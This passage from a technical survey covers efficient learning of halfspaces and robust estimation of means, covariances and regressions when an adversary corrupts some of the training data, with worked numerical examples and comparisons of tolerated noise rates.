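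Someone who trains on a dataset collected by others usually can't make such queries, but Neeman also used the algorithm to build a proper learner that needs only random examples. Its running time is that of polynomial regression plus a term that depends only on ε. No earlier proper agnostic learner on the cube ran in time 2^o(d) from random examples for every fixed ε. For Gaussian points, proper learners already existed. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) gives one that is also differentially private, meaning that no single example has much influence on its output. The number of examples it needs depends on the dimension in the same way as for ordinary polynomial regression.

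### Averaging and localisation

A learner that accepts an error of some constant multiple of η, instead of η + ε, can run in time polynomial in 1/ε as well. The simplest candidate algorithm averages yx over all the examples and uses the result as its weight vector. For clean Gaussian points labelled by a hyperplane through the origin, this average points in exactly the same direction as the true weight vector and has length √(2/π), or about 0.80.

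Averaging works well if the adversary can only flip labels. Flipping 1% of the labels moves the average by at most about 0.053 in any other direction, which causes an error of about 2.1%. An adversary that can plant points does more damage. In 1,000 dimensions a typical Gaussian point has length √1000, or about 32, so planted points of that length cannot be distinguished by length alone. If 1% of the examples are planted and all pull in the same direction, they move the average by 0.32 and cause an error of about 12%. To reach error ε in d dimensions, averaging tolerates a malicious noise rate of order ε/√d.

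Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, removed the dependence on d. They assume that the clean points are *isotropic* log-concave, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and that the target hyperplane passes through the origin. Each round of their algorithm starts with a weight vector w of error at most e and reduces the error by a constant factor:

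1. Draw new examples and keep only those in a band around the current hyperplane, with a width proportional to e.
2. Give each of these points a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight must be close to 1, and for every direction v close to w, the weighted average of (v·x)² must be no larger than clean points could produce.
3. Draw a training set according to these weights.
4. Among the vectors close to w, find one that minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(v·x)/τ), with τ proportional to the width of the band.

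The target and every vector the algorithm considers are close to w, so they almost always classify points outside the band the same way. Mistakes therefore matter only inside the band, which contains a share of the points proportional to e, so a small constant error rate there is enough for the round to succeed. About log(1/ε) rounds bring the error down to ε.

The adversary can place all its points inside the band. If the target error ε is 5% and the last band contains 5% of the clean points, an overall noise rate of 0.5% becomes about 9% inside the band. The algorithm therefore tolerates a noise rate of Cε for some constant C. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited running time.

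Step 2 guards against planted points that lie inside the band but so far out along it that a single one could have more hinge loss than all the clean points together. Klivans, Long and Servedio had already removed points that caused an unusually large variance in some direction. Their method tolerated a rate of order ε³/log²(d/ε) for log-concave points. Awasthi and colleagues check only directions close to w, in which the clean points inside the band have a variance of order e² instead of 1, so planted points are much easier to detect. The conditions on the weights form a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for each direction. An algorithm can still solve it by finding the direction with the largest weighted variance, which identifies a violated constraint if there is one.

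When the adversary corrupts only labels, the same approach gives an error of order η + ε. In 2015 Daniely combined localisation with polynomial regression. For points distributed uniformly on the sphere, the resulting algorithm has error at most 1 + μ times that of the best halfspace, for any fixed μ > 0.

### Nasty noise and other hyperplanes

A nasty adversary can also delete examples, and the target hyperplane may not pass through the origin. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that handles both difficulties for Gaussian points and learns any halfspace with error of order η.

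The algorithm uses the *Chow parameters* of the target c\*, which are the averages of c\*(x) and of c\*(x)x_i for each coordinate i. In 1961 C. K. Chow proved that these d + 1 numbers determine a halfspace. The algorithm first estimates them from the corrupted data, using a spectral filter that repeatedly removes points with unusually extreme values. It then looks for a halfspace with nearly the same parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues also use averages of c\*(x) times products of coordinates to learn polynomial threshold functions and intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces. The error for these classes does not depend on the dimension and tends to zero with η, but it need not be proportional to η.

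All these algorithms need to know something about the distribution, such as its mean and variance. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) removes this requirement when the adversary corrupts only labels. Its polynomial-time learner outputs a halfspace whose error is at most a constant times the optimal error, plus ε, for any full-dimensional log-concave distribution, even if the mean and covariance are unknown. When both classes are reasonably common, the learner shifts the data along the line between the two class means so that the hyperplane to be learned passes through the origin.

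### What a margin allows

The second assumption is that every clean point has length at most 1 and lies at least a margin γ from the target hyperplane, with no other restriction on the distribution. In 2003 Rocco Servedio gave an efficient learner that tolerates a malicious noise rate of order εγ under this assumption. For γ = 0.1 and a target error ε of 10%, that rate is about 1%, ignoring constants. The assumption helps most when γ is well above 1/d, since Kearns and Li's method already tolerates a rate of order ε/d without assuming a margin.

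In 2011 Long and Servedio raised the tolerance to εγ√log(1/γ), about 1.5 times as much when γ = 0.1, using an algorithm that does not minimise a convex loss. They also proved that no algorithm that minimises a convex loss, as an SVM does, can tolerate more than order εγ on all data with margin γ.

A two-dimensional example shows how minimising the hinge loss can fail. Suppose 900 clean points lie at (0.1, 0.9) and 100 lie at (0.1, −0.1), all with positive labels. The weights (10, 0) give every point a score of 1, so the clean hinge loss is zero, and the margin γ is 0.1. The adversary adds 12 copies of (1, 0) labelled negative, each with a loss of 11 under these weights, for a total of 132. The weights (−1, 1.22) reduce the loss on the 900 points and the planted points to zero, and give the other 100 points a loss of 1.22 each, for a total of 122. These weights minimise the total loss, but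 they misclassify 10% of the clean points.

In this example, each planted point pulls the weights in the wrong direction with a force of 1, its length. Each of the 100 clean points near the hyperplane pulls them back with a force of only γ = 0.1, for a total of 10. In general, a group that makes up a fraction ε of the clean data can offset planted points that make up only about a fraction εγ of the data.

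### Agnostic learning with a margin

With a margin, the agnostic learner's task is to come close to the best *margin error*, which counts a point as a mistake if the halfspace misclassifies it or if it lies within γ of the hyperplane. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* gives a proper learner with error at most 1.01 times this optimum, plus ε, in time

poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/γ²),

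where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If the current hypothesis w still makes too many mistakes, the difference between w and the best vector must have a large average squared product with the misclassified points. It therefore has a substantial component in the subspace spanned by the leading principal directions of those points, and about 1/γ² directions are enough. The algorithm tries a grid of vectors in this subspace, adds each one to w and continues from every result.

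Improper learners that use polynomials take only 2^Õ(1/γ) time. For γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 2¹⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the proper learner. But the improper learners need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ, while the proper learner needs only about 1/(ε²γ²).

The same paper proves that a proper learner cannot do much better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomised algorithms, since any constant-factor guarantee then takes time 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))). The proof turns a formula with n variables into data with a margin of order 1/√n. The refutation of ETH does little damage to this theorem, because the exponent already contained an o(1) term. That term comes from the first step of the proof, which widens the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and makes the formula slightly longer. Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis, extended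 to randomised algorithms, therefore gives the same bound, and with it the separation between proper and improper learning.

The factor 1.01 also matters. A proper learner whose error was within ε of the optimum, without the factor 1.01, and that ran in time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε) would make Clique fixed-parameter tractable, contradicting the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Long and Servedio's algorithm runs in time polynomial in 1/γ as well as in d and 1/ε, but its error may be about 1/(γ√log(1/γ)) times the optimum.

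### Combining a margin with a distribution

*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) examines why SVMs often tolerate bad labels in practice despite discouraging worst-case results. Its explanation requires the clean data to have a margin and *dense pancakes*. For a direction w, the *pancake* around a clean point is the set of clean points whose scores y(w·x) are close to its own. The pancakes are dense if, in every direction, nearly every clean point's pancake contains at least a fixed fraction ρ of the clean points.

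Suppose that minimising the hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most 1/γ gives a classifier that misclassifies a clean point whose pancake is dense. If the pancake has half-width γ/2, the other points in it have scores of at most 1/2, so they also have a positive loss. Each of them pulls the weights towards the target by at least γ, for a total pull of about ργn, where n is the number of examples. The corrupted points have to balance this, and their combined pull is at most the length of the sum of their vectors. If that length is less than about half of ργn, the point cannot have been misclassified.

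In the two-dimensional example above, the pancake around each of the 100 points near the hyperplane contains only points from that group, so ρ is no larger than the target error ε. This is how ε enters Long and Servedio's barrier. If the clean points come from a mixture of a few log-concave distributions, ρ is a constant, and the hinge loss tolerates a malicious noise rate of order γ, however small ε is.

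Talwar obtains a much better result when the adversary can only flip labels. If the data is scaled so that points in d dimensions have length about 1, the points with flipped labels are still spread out in many directions, so the sum of m of them has a length of only about m/√d. With a margin of at least C/√d for a large enough constant C, the adversary can flip a constant share of the labels with almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. A small share of the genuine points can also violate the margin, because they can be counted as corrupted.

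### Reweighting the hinge loss

Planted points are more harmful than flipped labels because the adversary can line them up. Jie Shen's *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* limits this by giving each example a weight q_i before training. After removing points that are too long, the algorithm solves a linear program for weights that satisfy three conditions:

- Each q_i lies between 0 and 1.
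- The weights add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is twice an upper bound on the noise rate.
- For every unit vector w, the average of q_i(w·x_i)² is at most 2(1/d + r²), where r bounds the length of each component's mean.

It then minimises Σ q_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i)) over vectors w of length at most 1/γ. Unlike localisation, it computes the weights q_i only once and checks the variance in every direction.

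Consider 10,000 dimensions, with r set to 0 for simplicity. A typical clean point has length 1, but the average of (w·x)² is only 0.0001 in any one direction. If 1% of the examples are planted points of length 1, all in the same direction, they raise that average by 0.01, which is fifty times the permitted 0.0002, so their weights must fall sharply. The adversary does better with shorter points. At length 0.1, the planted points add only about 0.0001 to the 0.0001 from the clean points, so they can keep nearly all their weight, but their combined pull is about 0.001n instead of 0.01n. In general, the pull is at most of order n√(η/d). The clean points in a dense pancake pull back with a force of order γn. Since γ is at least of order 1/√d, the factors of √d cancel, and the tolerable noise rate does not depend on d, γ or ε.

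Long and Servedio's theorem still holds, but it covers minimising a fixed convex loss on arbitrary data with a margin, whereas Shen uses a different loss and assumes more about the data. The new loss alone would not be enough. In the two-dimensional example, the 1,000 clean points have a total squared first coordinate of 10, and the planted points raise it to 22, so a limit of 20, twice the clean value, would leave the planted points' weights almost unchanged. The dense-pancake assumption removes the factor ε from the barrier, and the weights remove the factor γ.

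Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) does not apply either. Their attack needs two possible targets that disagree on a small share of the clean points, and Shen's assumptions exclude such pairs unless that share is negligible.

These assumptions are restrictive. The clean points must come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction and a mean of length at most 2γ. The margin γ must be at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d. For ε = 0.1, every clean point must therefore lie at least 48 standard deviations from the hyperplane. The theorem allows a noise rate of up to 2^(−32), about one example in four billion. For d = 1,000 and a 10% chance of failure, it requires about 4.5 trillion examples, of which the adversary may corrupt about a thousand. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, and the last step of the proof allows a rate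 of 2^(−28), but the method cannot come close to a rate of 1/2.

The table compares the malicious noise rates that efficient learners tolerate. The last column is for ε = 1%, γ = 0.1 and a million dimensions, ignoring constants.

| Assumption about the clean data | Method | Tolerated rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repeated small samples | ε/d | 0.000001% |
| Margin | Servedio | εγ | 0.1% |
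| Margin | Long and Servedio | εγ√log(1/γ) | 0.15% |
| Isotropic log-concave | Localisation | ε | 1% |
| Margin and log-concave mixture | Plain hinge loss | γ | 10% |
| Margin and log-concave mixture | Reweighted hinge loss | Constant | 2^(−32) proved |

Zeng and Shen's *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* adapts the method to targets that use only s of the d features. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to s² log⁵ d instead of d. The algorithm also limits the sum of the absolute weights to √s, which favours halfspaces with few large weights. Finding the sparse direction with the largest variance is NP-hard, so the algorithm replaces the third condition with a semidefinite program. It tolerates a noise rate of up to 2^(−28). Zeng and Shen say that choosing the constants more carefully would allow 2^(−9)/k² for a mixture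 of k distributions, or about 0.05% when k = 2. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) extends the approach to more than two classes.

### Can a learner check the assumptions?

A learner can partly check its hypothesis without assuming anything about the points by testing it on fresh examples with malicious noise. The disagreement rate is at least 1 − η times the clean error, so a hypothesis that disagrees with 6% of the examples at η = 5% has a clean error of at most about 6.3%. But if every planted example has the wrong label, even a perfect hypothesis disagrees with 5% of the examples, so the test cannot certify a clean error below 5.26%. Any stronger guarantee, such as Shen's, has to rely on its assumptions.

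An agnostic learner can use test data to estimate its hypothesis's error on the corrupted labels, but not to tell whether another halfspace would do much better. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022) addressed this problem by introducing *testable learning*, in which the learner may refuse to output a hypothesis. If the points follow the assumed distribution, the learner must output a hypothesis with high probability. Any hypothesis it outputs must have error within ε of the best halfspace's error, whatever the true distribution is.

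The learner can check only the low-order *moments* of the points, which are averages of products of coordinates, because polynomial regression only requires polynomials that approximate halfspaces well on average. Suppose one polynomial lies above a halfspace everywhere, another lies below it everywhere, and they differ by only ε on average under the Gaussian distribution. The average of a polynomial depends only on the distribution's moments, so the two polynomials are equally close under any distribution with the same low-order moments, which the learner can estimate from the data. For the cube, the original analysis used polynomials of degree (20/ε⁴) ln²(1/ε), which is about a million for ε = 0.1. For Gaussian points, later work reduced the running time to d^Õ(1/ε²), nearly the same as without a test.

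Membership queries help less in testable learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a proper testable learner that uses them, but it needs d^Õ(1/ε²) samples and queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2026) proves that a testable learner with queries can't be super-polynomially faster than the best ordinary learner that uses the same number of random examples. Fast query algorithms such as Neeman's may therefore be possible only when the learner can assume the distribution without testing it.

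Algorithms can also test the noise model. Goel, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave a polynomial-time learner for Gaussian points with Massart noise that either certifies that its hypothesis is nearly optimal or reports that the data violate the assumptions. They also showed that testing can be much harder than learning. If the labels are uniformly random, any hypothesis is optimal, but a testable learner needs super-polynomial time because it has to rule out a hidden pattern in the labels.

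In all this work the adversary corrupts only labels, so the points themselves are reliable evidence about the distribution. If it could also plant points, it could make the tests fail and the learner refuse otherwise good data. For example, the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian coordinate is 3, but planting one point in a thousand with a value of 10 raises it to about 13.

A margin is no easier to verify. It is NP-hard to check whether some hyperplane through the origin has a margin of at least γ on all but z of the examples, since this is equivalent to the one-class problem of SVM with outliers once each point is multiplied by its label. Shen's algorithm partly checks its assumptions. If no weights satisfy its linear program, then the variance assumption is wrong, the noise rate is higher than expected, or, with small probability, the sample is unrepresentative. But the program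 can have a solution even when the clean data have neither a margin nor dense pancakes, and then the learned halfspace has no guarantee.

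## Can means, covariances and regressions be estimated from corrupted data?

The learner for Gaussian points under nasty noise starts by estimating averages from corrupted data. This is the simplest problem in *robust statistics*, which statisticians have studied since the 1960s. An adversary inspects n unlabeled points in d dimensions and replaces a fraction η of them with any points it likes. The learner then has to estimate the mean μ of the distribution that produced the clean points. Until 2016, every known method was either slow or inaccurate in high dimensions. Efficient algorithms can now estimate means, covariances and regressions with an error that doesn't grow with the dimension, as long as the clean data come from a well-behaved distribution.

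### Medians in many dimensions

Suppose the clean points come from a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. Without corruption, the average of n points is usually within about √(d/n) of μ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. But an adversary can move the average anywhere by planting a single point far enough away.

In one dimension, the median solves this problem. If 10% of the points are planted, all far to the right, the sample median lies at the 56th percentile of the clean points, only 0.14 standard deviations from μ. In d dimensions, a learner can take the median of each coordinate separately, but the combined error grows with d. If d = 10,000 and the planted points lie far to the right in every coordinate, each median moves by 0.14, for a combined error of 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. In general, the error is of order η√d.

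*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that other simple methods have the same weakness. These include taking the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and discarding distant points before averaging the rest. The adversary can still plant points at a typical distance from μ, about 100 in 10,000 dimensions, and line them up in one direction, as it can against averaging yx to learn a halfspace.

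John Tukey proposed a more accurate estimator in 1975. The *Tukey depth* of a point is the smallest share of the data that a hyperplane through it can cut off, and the *Tukey median* is the deepest point. The Tukey median's error is of order η + √(d/n), because a deep point is close to the median in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. But even finding the depth of a given point amounts to Johnson and Preparata's densest-hemisphere problem, and computing the Tukey median is NP-hard. According to Kamath's *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), every method before 2016 either took time exponential in d or had an error that grew polynomially with d. In 1997 Peter Huber, a pioneer of the field, complained that recently proposed techniques seemed unable to handle even a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

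### Outliers that shift the mean inflate the variance

Two groups overcame this obstacle in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is of order η√log(1/η) in any dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently gave one whose error grows with the dimension d, but only as √log d. According to EATCS's *The 2026 Gödel Prize*, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart won the prize, a leading award for theoretical computer science papers, for the first result.

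Their algorithm relies on a short calculation. Suppose the planted points, a fraction η of the data, move the average by δ in some direction v. Then they must lie, on average, a distance δ/η from μ along v. The average of their squared distances is at least the square of this, so they contribute at least

η(δ/η)² = δ²/η

to the variance along v, measured around μ. For η = 0.1, planted points at a distance of 100 move the average by 10 and raise the variance from 1 to about 901. At a distance of 10 they move the average by 1 and raise the variance to 9.9. At a distance of 1 they move it by only 0.1, and the variance is 0.99, so it gives no sign of the attack.

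A computer can quickly find the direction of largest variance because it is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The learner can therefore check the variance in all directions at once, but it has no fast way to check Tukey's depth.

Small variance also guarantees an accurate average, provided that the clean points are *stable*, meaning that their average and variance change little when the adversary deletes any fraction η of them. Gaussian samples are stable, but for η = 0.1, deleting the largest 10% of the values in one direction still moves the average by about 0.2 and lowers the variance. If the adversary replaces them with points 2.2 standard deviations out on the opposite side, the average moves by about 0.4 in total while the variance stays at 1. The error includes a factor of √log(1/η) because extreme values like the deleted ones lie about that far from the mean.

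### The filter algorithm

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction v in which the variance is largest.
3. If this variance is at most 1 + Cη log(1/η), for a suitable constant C, output the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, find a distance T such that far more points lie beyond T from the average along v than a Gaussian would produce. Remove those points and return to step 1.

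Such a distance must exist, because the variance could not be so large if the number of points beyond every distance were close to what a Gaussian produces. Diakonikolas and Kane show that one can choose T so that fewer than a third of the removed points are clean. Every round therefore brings the data closer to the clean sample. Each round also removes at least one point, so the algorithm stops within n rounds. In experiments on real datasets with planted outliers, a few rounds were usually enough.

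The filter does not have to remove every planted point. If the adversary scatters its points in random directions at a typical distance from μ, the learner may be unable to recognise them, but their effects on the average mostly cancel out.

For d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the guarantee needs on the order of d/η² points, or a million, of which 100,000 are planted. If the planted points all lie 100 from μ in the same direction, the first round removes them, because nearly every clean point is within 5 of μ along that direction. The table compares the orders of error for the same d and η. It uses natural logarithms and ignores constants and sampling error. The Lai, Rao and Vempala bound applies to an adversary that only adds points.

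| Estimator | Order of error | d = 10,000, η = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | η√d | 10 | Polynomial |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | η√log d | 0.30 | Polynomial |
| Filter | η√log(1/η) | 0.15 | Polynomial |
| Tukey median | η | 0.10 | Exponential in d |

The constants matter when the entries are this close. The attack that moves the average by 0.4 without raising the variance would get past the filter, and that shift is more than twice the 0.15 in the table.

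Lai, Rao and Vempala's method repeatedly halves the dimension. After the learner removes points that are obviously too far away, the average variance over all directions can't be much above 1, so corruption can't have inflated the variance much in the half of the directions where it is smallest. The learner accepts the average in those directions and repeats the procedure in the others. For d = 10,000 this takes about 13 stages. The errors of the stages are perpendicular to one another, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of stages.

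### Unknown variances and covariances

The filter needs a bound on the variance of the clean data. If the only assumption about the clean distribution is that its variance is at most 1 in every direction, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order √η. A fraction η of the clean points might lie at a distance of 1/√η in one direction. They contribute about √η to the mean without pushing the variance above 1, and the adversary can delete them all.

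Efficient algorithms match this limit. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a follow-up by the six prize-winners, extended the filter to this setting. Because the learner has no Gaussian tails to compare against, it removes points at random. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that considers only the fraction η of points that are most extreme along v and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance from the average. In expectation, it removes at least as many planted points as clean ones. For η = 0.1, the error is on the order of √η, or about 0.32, which is about twice that for a Gaussian with known variance.

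Estimating a covariance matrix is like estimating the mean of all the products x_i x_j. Filtering these products requires their variances, which depend on the fourth moments of the points. For a Gaussian, the covariance determines the fourth moments, so the learner can start with a rough estimate of the covariance, use it to filter the products, and repeat with the improved estimate. The learned Gaussian differs from the true one by order η log(1/η) in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The method needs about d²/η² points, ignoring logarithmic factors, or ten billion for d = 10,000 and η = 0.1. No algorithm can succeed with far fewer, since a covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries.

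### Where efficient algorithms fall short

For Gaussian means, the filter's error is larger than the statistical limit by a factor of √log(1/η). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) gave evidence in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that efficient algorithms can't avoid this factor when the adversary may replace points. Their hard datasets look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one. The clean mean is shifted along the hidden direction, but the adversary makes the first m moments of the corrupted data match those of a standard Gaussian. Averages of products of up to m coordinates therefore don't help find the hidden direction, and there are about d^(m+1) products of m+1 coordinates to examine.

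It follows that a statistical query algorithm with error of order η needs either exponentially many queries or a precision of about d^(−(log(1/η))^(1/4)), ignoring constants in the exponent. The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches this error in time roughly d^√log(1/η). For a fixed η both bounds are polynomial in d, and the exponents grow very slowly as η shrinks. If one point in a million is corrupted, (log(1/η))^(1/4) is 1.9 and √log(1/η) is 3.7. The loss in accuracy is therefore also less than a factor of four, ignoring constants. If the adversary can only add points, an efficient algorithm reaches error of order η.

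Other gaps are in the number of samples needed. Suppose the learner knows that at most k coordinates of μ are nonzero. With unlimited computation, on the order of k log d samples are enough, even if a small fraction are corrupted. The known efficient algorithms need about k² log d samples when the data are corrupted. For k = 30 and d = 10,000, that is about 8,300 samples instead of 280, ignoring constants. Like Zeng and Shen's learner for sparse halfspaces, these algorithms replace an NP-hard search for the worst sparse direction with a relaxed version, which requires more data.

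Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that statistical query algorithms can't substantially improve on k² samples. For any constant c between 0 and 1, such an algorithm needs at least d^Ω(ck^c) queries if it is limited to about k^(2−3c) samples. They found a similar gap for estimating the covariance of a Gaussian to within a factor of two in every direction. On the order of d samples are enough with unlimited computation, but efficient algorithms seem to need about d². Both bounds hold even if the adversary can only add points.

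Corruption can also increase the number of samples that any algorithm needs, regardless of its running time. On the order of √d/ε² clean samples are enough to distinguish a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero from one whose mean has length at least ε. If the adversary can corrupt a fraction ε/100 of the data in the second case, the number rises to order d for fixed ε. In 10,000 dimensions, that is an increase from about 100 samples to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

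### Weaker assumptions and higher moments

A bound on the fourth moments of the clean data should allow an error below √η. If a fraction η of the points lie at distance a in some direction, they contribute ηa⁴ to the fourth moment. If the fourth moment is at most 1, then a is at most η^(−1/4), and these points shift the mean by at most η^(3/4). For η = 0.01, this limit is about 0.03, compared with √η = 0.1. With unlimited computing time, a bound on the p-th moments allows an error of order η^(1−1/p).

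To exploit this bound, existing methods have to check the fourth moment in every direction, which can't be done by computing an eigenvector. Boaz Barak and others proved in 2012 that approximating the largest fourth moment even to within a constant factor is at least as hard as the small-set expansion problem. Hopkins and Li strengthened this result in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019), showing that the problem is still hard if the learner only has to distinguish between data whose first 100 moments, say, are all similar to a Gaussian's and data with a very large fourth moment in some direction.

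The reduction turns each vertex of a graph into a point whose coordinates come from the graph's leading eigenvectors. A small set of vertices with few edges leading out becomes a small group of points that lie far out in the same direction, which makes the fourth moment in that direction large. If every small set has many edges leading out, no direction has such a group.

The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is still unproved, and the result concerns checking moments rather than estimating the mean, so a learner might find an accurate estimate without being able to check the assumption behind it. Hopkins and Li also proved that improving on √η is hard when the distribution satisfies a related condition called *resilience*, which limits how far the mean can move when a small part of the distribution is discarded. But this proof relies on a stronger, nonstandard hypothesis in which the graph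 has essentially only one small set with few outgoing edges.

Statistical query bounds can't settle the question for bounded moments, because they bound only the number of queries, not the time needed to compute an estimate from the answers. A polynomial number of queries provides enough information to reach the error η^(1−1/p), but the only known ways to compute the estimate from the answers take exponential time.

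Progress has come from assuming that the moment bounds have simple proofs. The sum-of-squares method can find such a proof when the difference between the bound and the moment is a sum of squared polynomials. For example, let x have two coordinates, each 1 or −1 by an independent coin toss. The average of (v·x)⁴ is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴, and

3(v₁² + v₂²)² − (v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴) = 2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴.

The right side is a sum of squares, so the fourth moment is at most 3 for every v of length 1. When the clean distribution has proofs like this for its k-th moments, an efficient algorithm can reach an error of order η^(1−1/k).

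A distribution is *subgaussian* if its tails in every direction fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. In *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) proved that all subgaussian distributions have such proofs, though many researchers had suspected that some do not. When the learner doesn't know the covariance, the best efficient guarantee for general subgaussian data had been an error of order √η. It is now of order η^(1−1/k) for any fixed k, in time (d/η)^poly(k). For η = 0.01 and k = 10, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.016, ignoring constants that depend on k.

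This doesn't contradict Hopkins and Li, because their hard distributions have Gaussian-like moments only up to some fixed order, while a subgaussian distribution satisfies the moment bounds at every order. The running time probably has to grow with k. Lower bounds for statistical queries, low-degree polynomials and the sum-of-squares method suggest that an efficient algorithm with error η^(1−1/t) needs d^Ω(t) samples.

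### Regression

Least trimmed squares is hard to approximate within any factor on contrived data. In 2018 Klivans, Kothari and Meka gave a polynomial-time algorithm for linear regression that works when the clean points are well distributed, even if the adversary corrupts both x and y. It finds a linear function whose squared error on clean data is close to the best possible.

They assume that the distribution of x is *hypercontractive*, meaning that its higher moments in each direction are at most a constant times the corresponding power of its standard deviation in that direction. They also require these bounds to have sum-of-squares proofs. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. In the customs example, suppose one feature is 1 for the 4% of travellers on the night ferry and 0 for everyone else. If the adversary deletes all the records of those travellers, the learner has no information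 about the feature's weight. The average fourth power of this feature is 25 times the square of its average squared value, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian with mean zero.

The assumption helps because it prevents a wrong weight vector's errors from being concentrated in a few points. Suppose the adversary replaces 1% of the points and the learner discards another 1%, leaving at least 98% of the original sample. Let u be the difference between the wrong weight vector and the correct one, so that u·x is the difference between their predictions. For Gaussian points, whose fourth-moment ratio is 3, the missing 2% can account for at most √(0.02 × 3), or about 24%, of the average of (u·x)². At least three-quarters of that average therefore comes from original points that the learner kept. The learner also requires the kept points to satisfy the moment bounds, so that a few planted points can't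 dominate the fit. Any set of discards that meets these conditions is good enough, and the sum-of-squares method can solve a relaxed version of the search for one.

In 2021 Bakshi and Prasad gave a more accurate algorithm. When the noise in y is independent of x and the k-th moments are well behaved, its excess squared error is of order η^(2−2/k), or about 0.001 for η = 0.01 and k = 4, ignoring constants. The 2024 theorem on subgaussian distributions then removed the need to assume sum-of-squares proofs separately, because it implies that they exist whenever the points are subgaussian after rescaling to variance 1 in every direction. For Gaussian points and an adversary that only adds data, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives a nearly linear-time algorithm that estimates the weights to within order η.

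### Filtering gradients during training

Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a robust estimator of the mean can also make other training methods robust. Many learners minimise an average loss by moving against its *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each example has its own gradient, and the learner must estimate their average over the clean examples.

In 2018 five of the six prize-winners and Jacob Steinhardt introduced SEVER, which applies the filter to gradients. It trains an ordinary model on all the data. At the resulting weights, it computes the gradient of each example's loss, subtracts the average gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes examples with unusually large components in that direction, then retrains and repeats these steps until the variance is no longer suspiciously large.

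SEVER works for the same reason as the method for means. If planted examples make up 1% of the data and hold the weights at a point where the clean examples have average gradient g, the planted gradients must average −99g to cancel it. This adds about 98‖g‖² to the gradients' variance. So if the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, an attack that SEVER doesn't detect can leave an average clean gradient of length at most about σ√η. For a convex loss, the excess loss on clean data is at most this length times the distance between the learned weights and the best ones.

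For an SVM, the gradient of the hinge loss is −yx for a point inside the margin or on the wrong side, and zero for every other point. SEVER therefore looks for groups of examples that pull the weights in the same direction, much as Shen's algorithm does when it reweights the hinge loss. In a spam classification experiment, an SVM trained on clean data had a test error of 3%. With 1% of the data corrupted, the error was 7.4% with SEVER and 13.4% to 20.5% with the other defences. In a second experiment, the same researchers used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict the activity of candidate drugs. With 10% corruption, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

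The guarantee for SVMs concerns the hinge loss, which can be large even when the halfspace makes few mistakes, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of agnostic learning.

### When most of the data are corrupt

If fewer than half the points are clean, no algorithm can always identify the right mean. For example, if a third of the points come from a Gaussian, the adversary can use the other two-thirds to imitate two more Gaussians with different means, and no algorithm can tell which of the three is genuine. *List-decodable* learning therefore lets the learner output a short list of answers, and only one has to be close to the truth.

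In 2017 Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave an efficient algorithm for this problem. If a fraction α of the points are clean and their variance is at most 1 in every direction, the algorithm returns a list of order 1/α candidates, one of which is within about 1/√α of μ, up to logarithmic factors. A few examples known to be clean are enough to choose a good candidate from the list.

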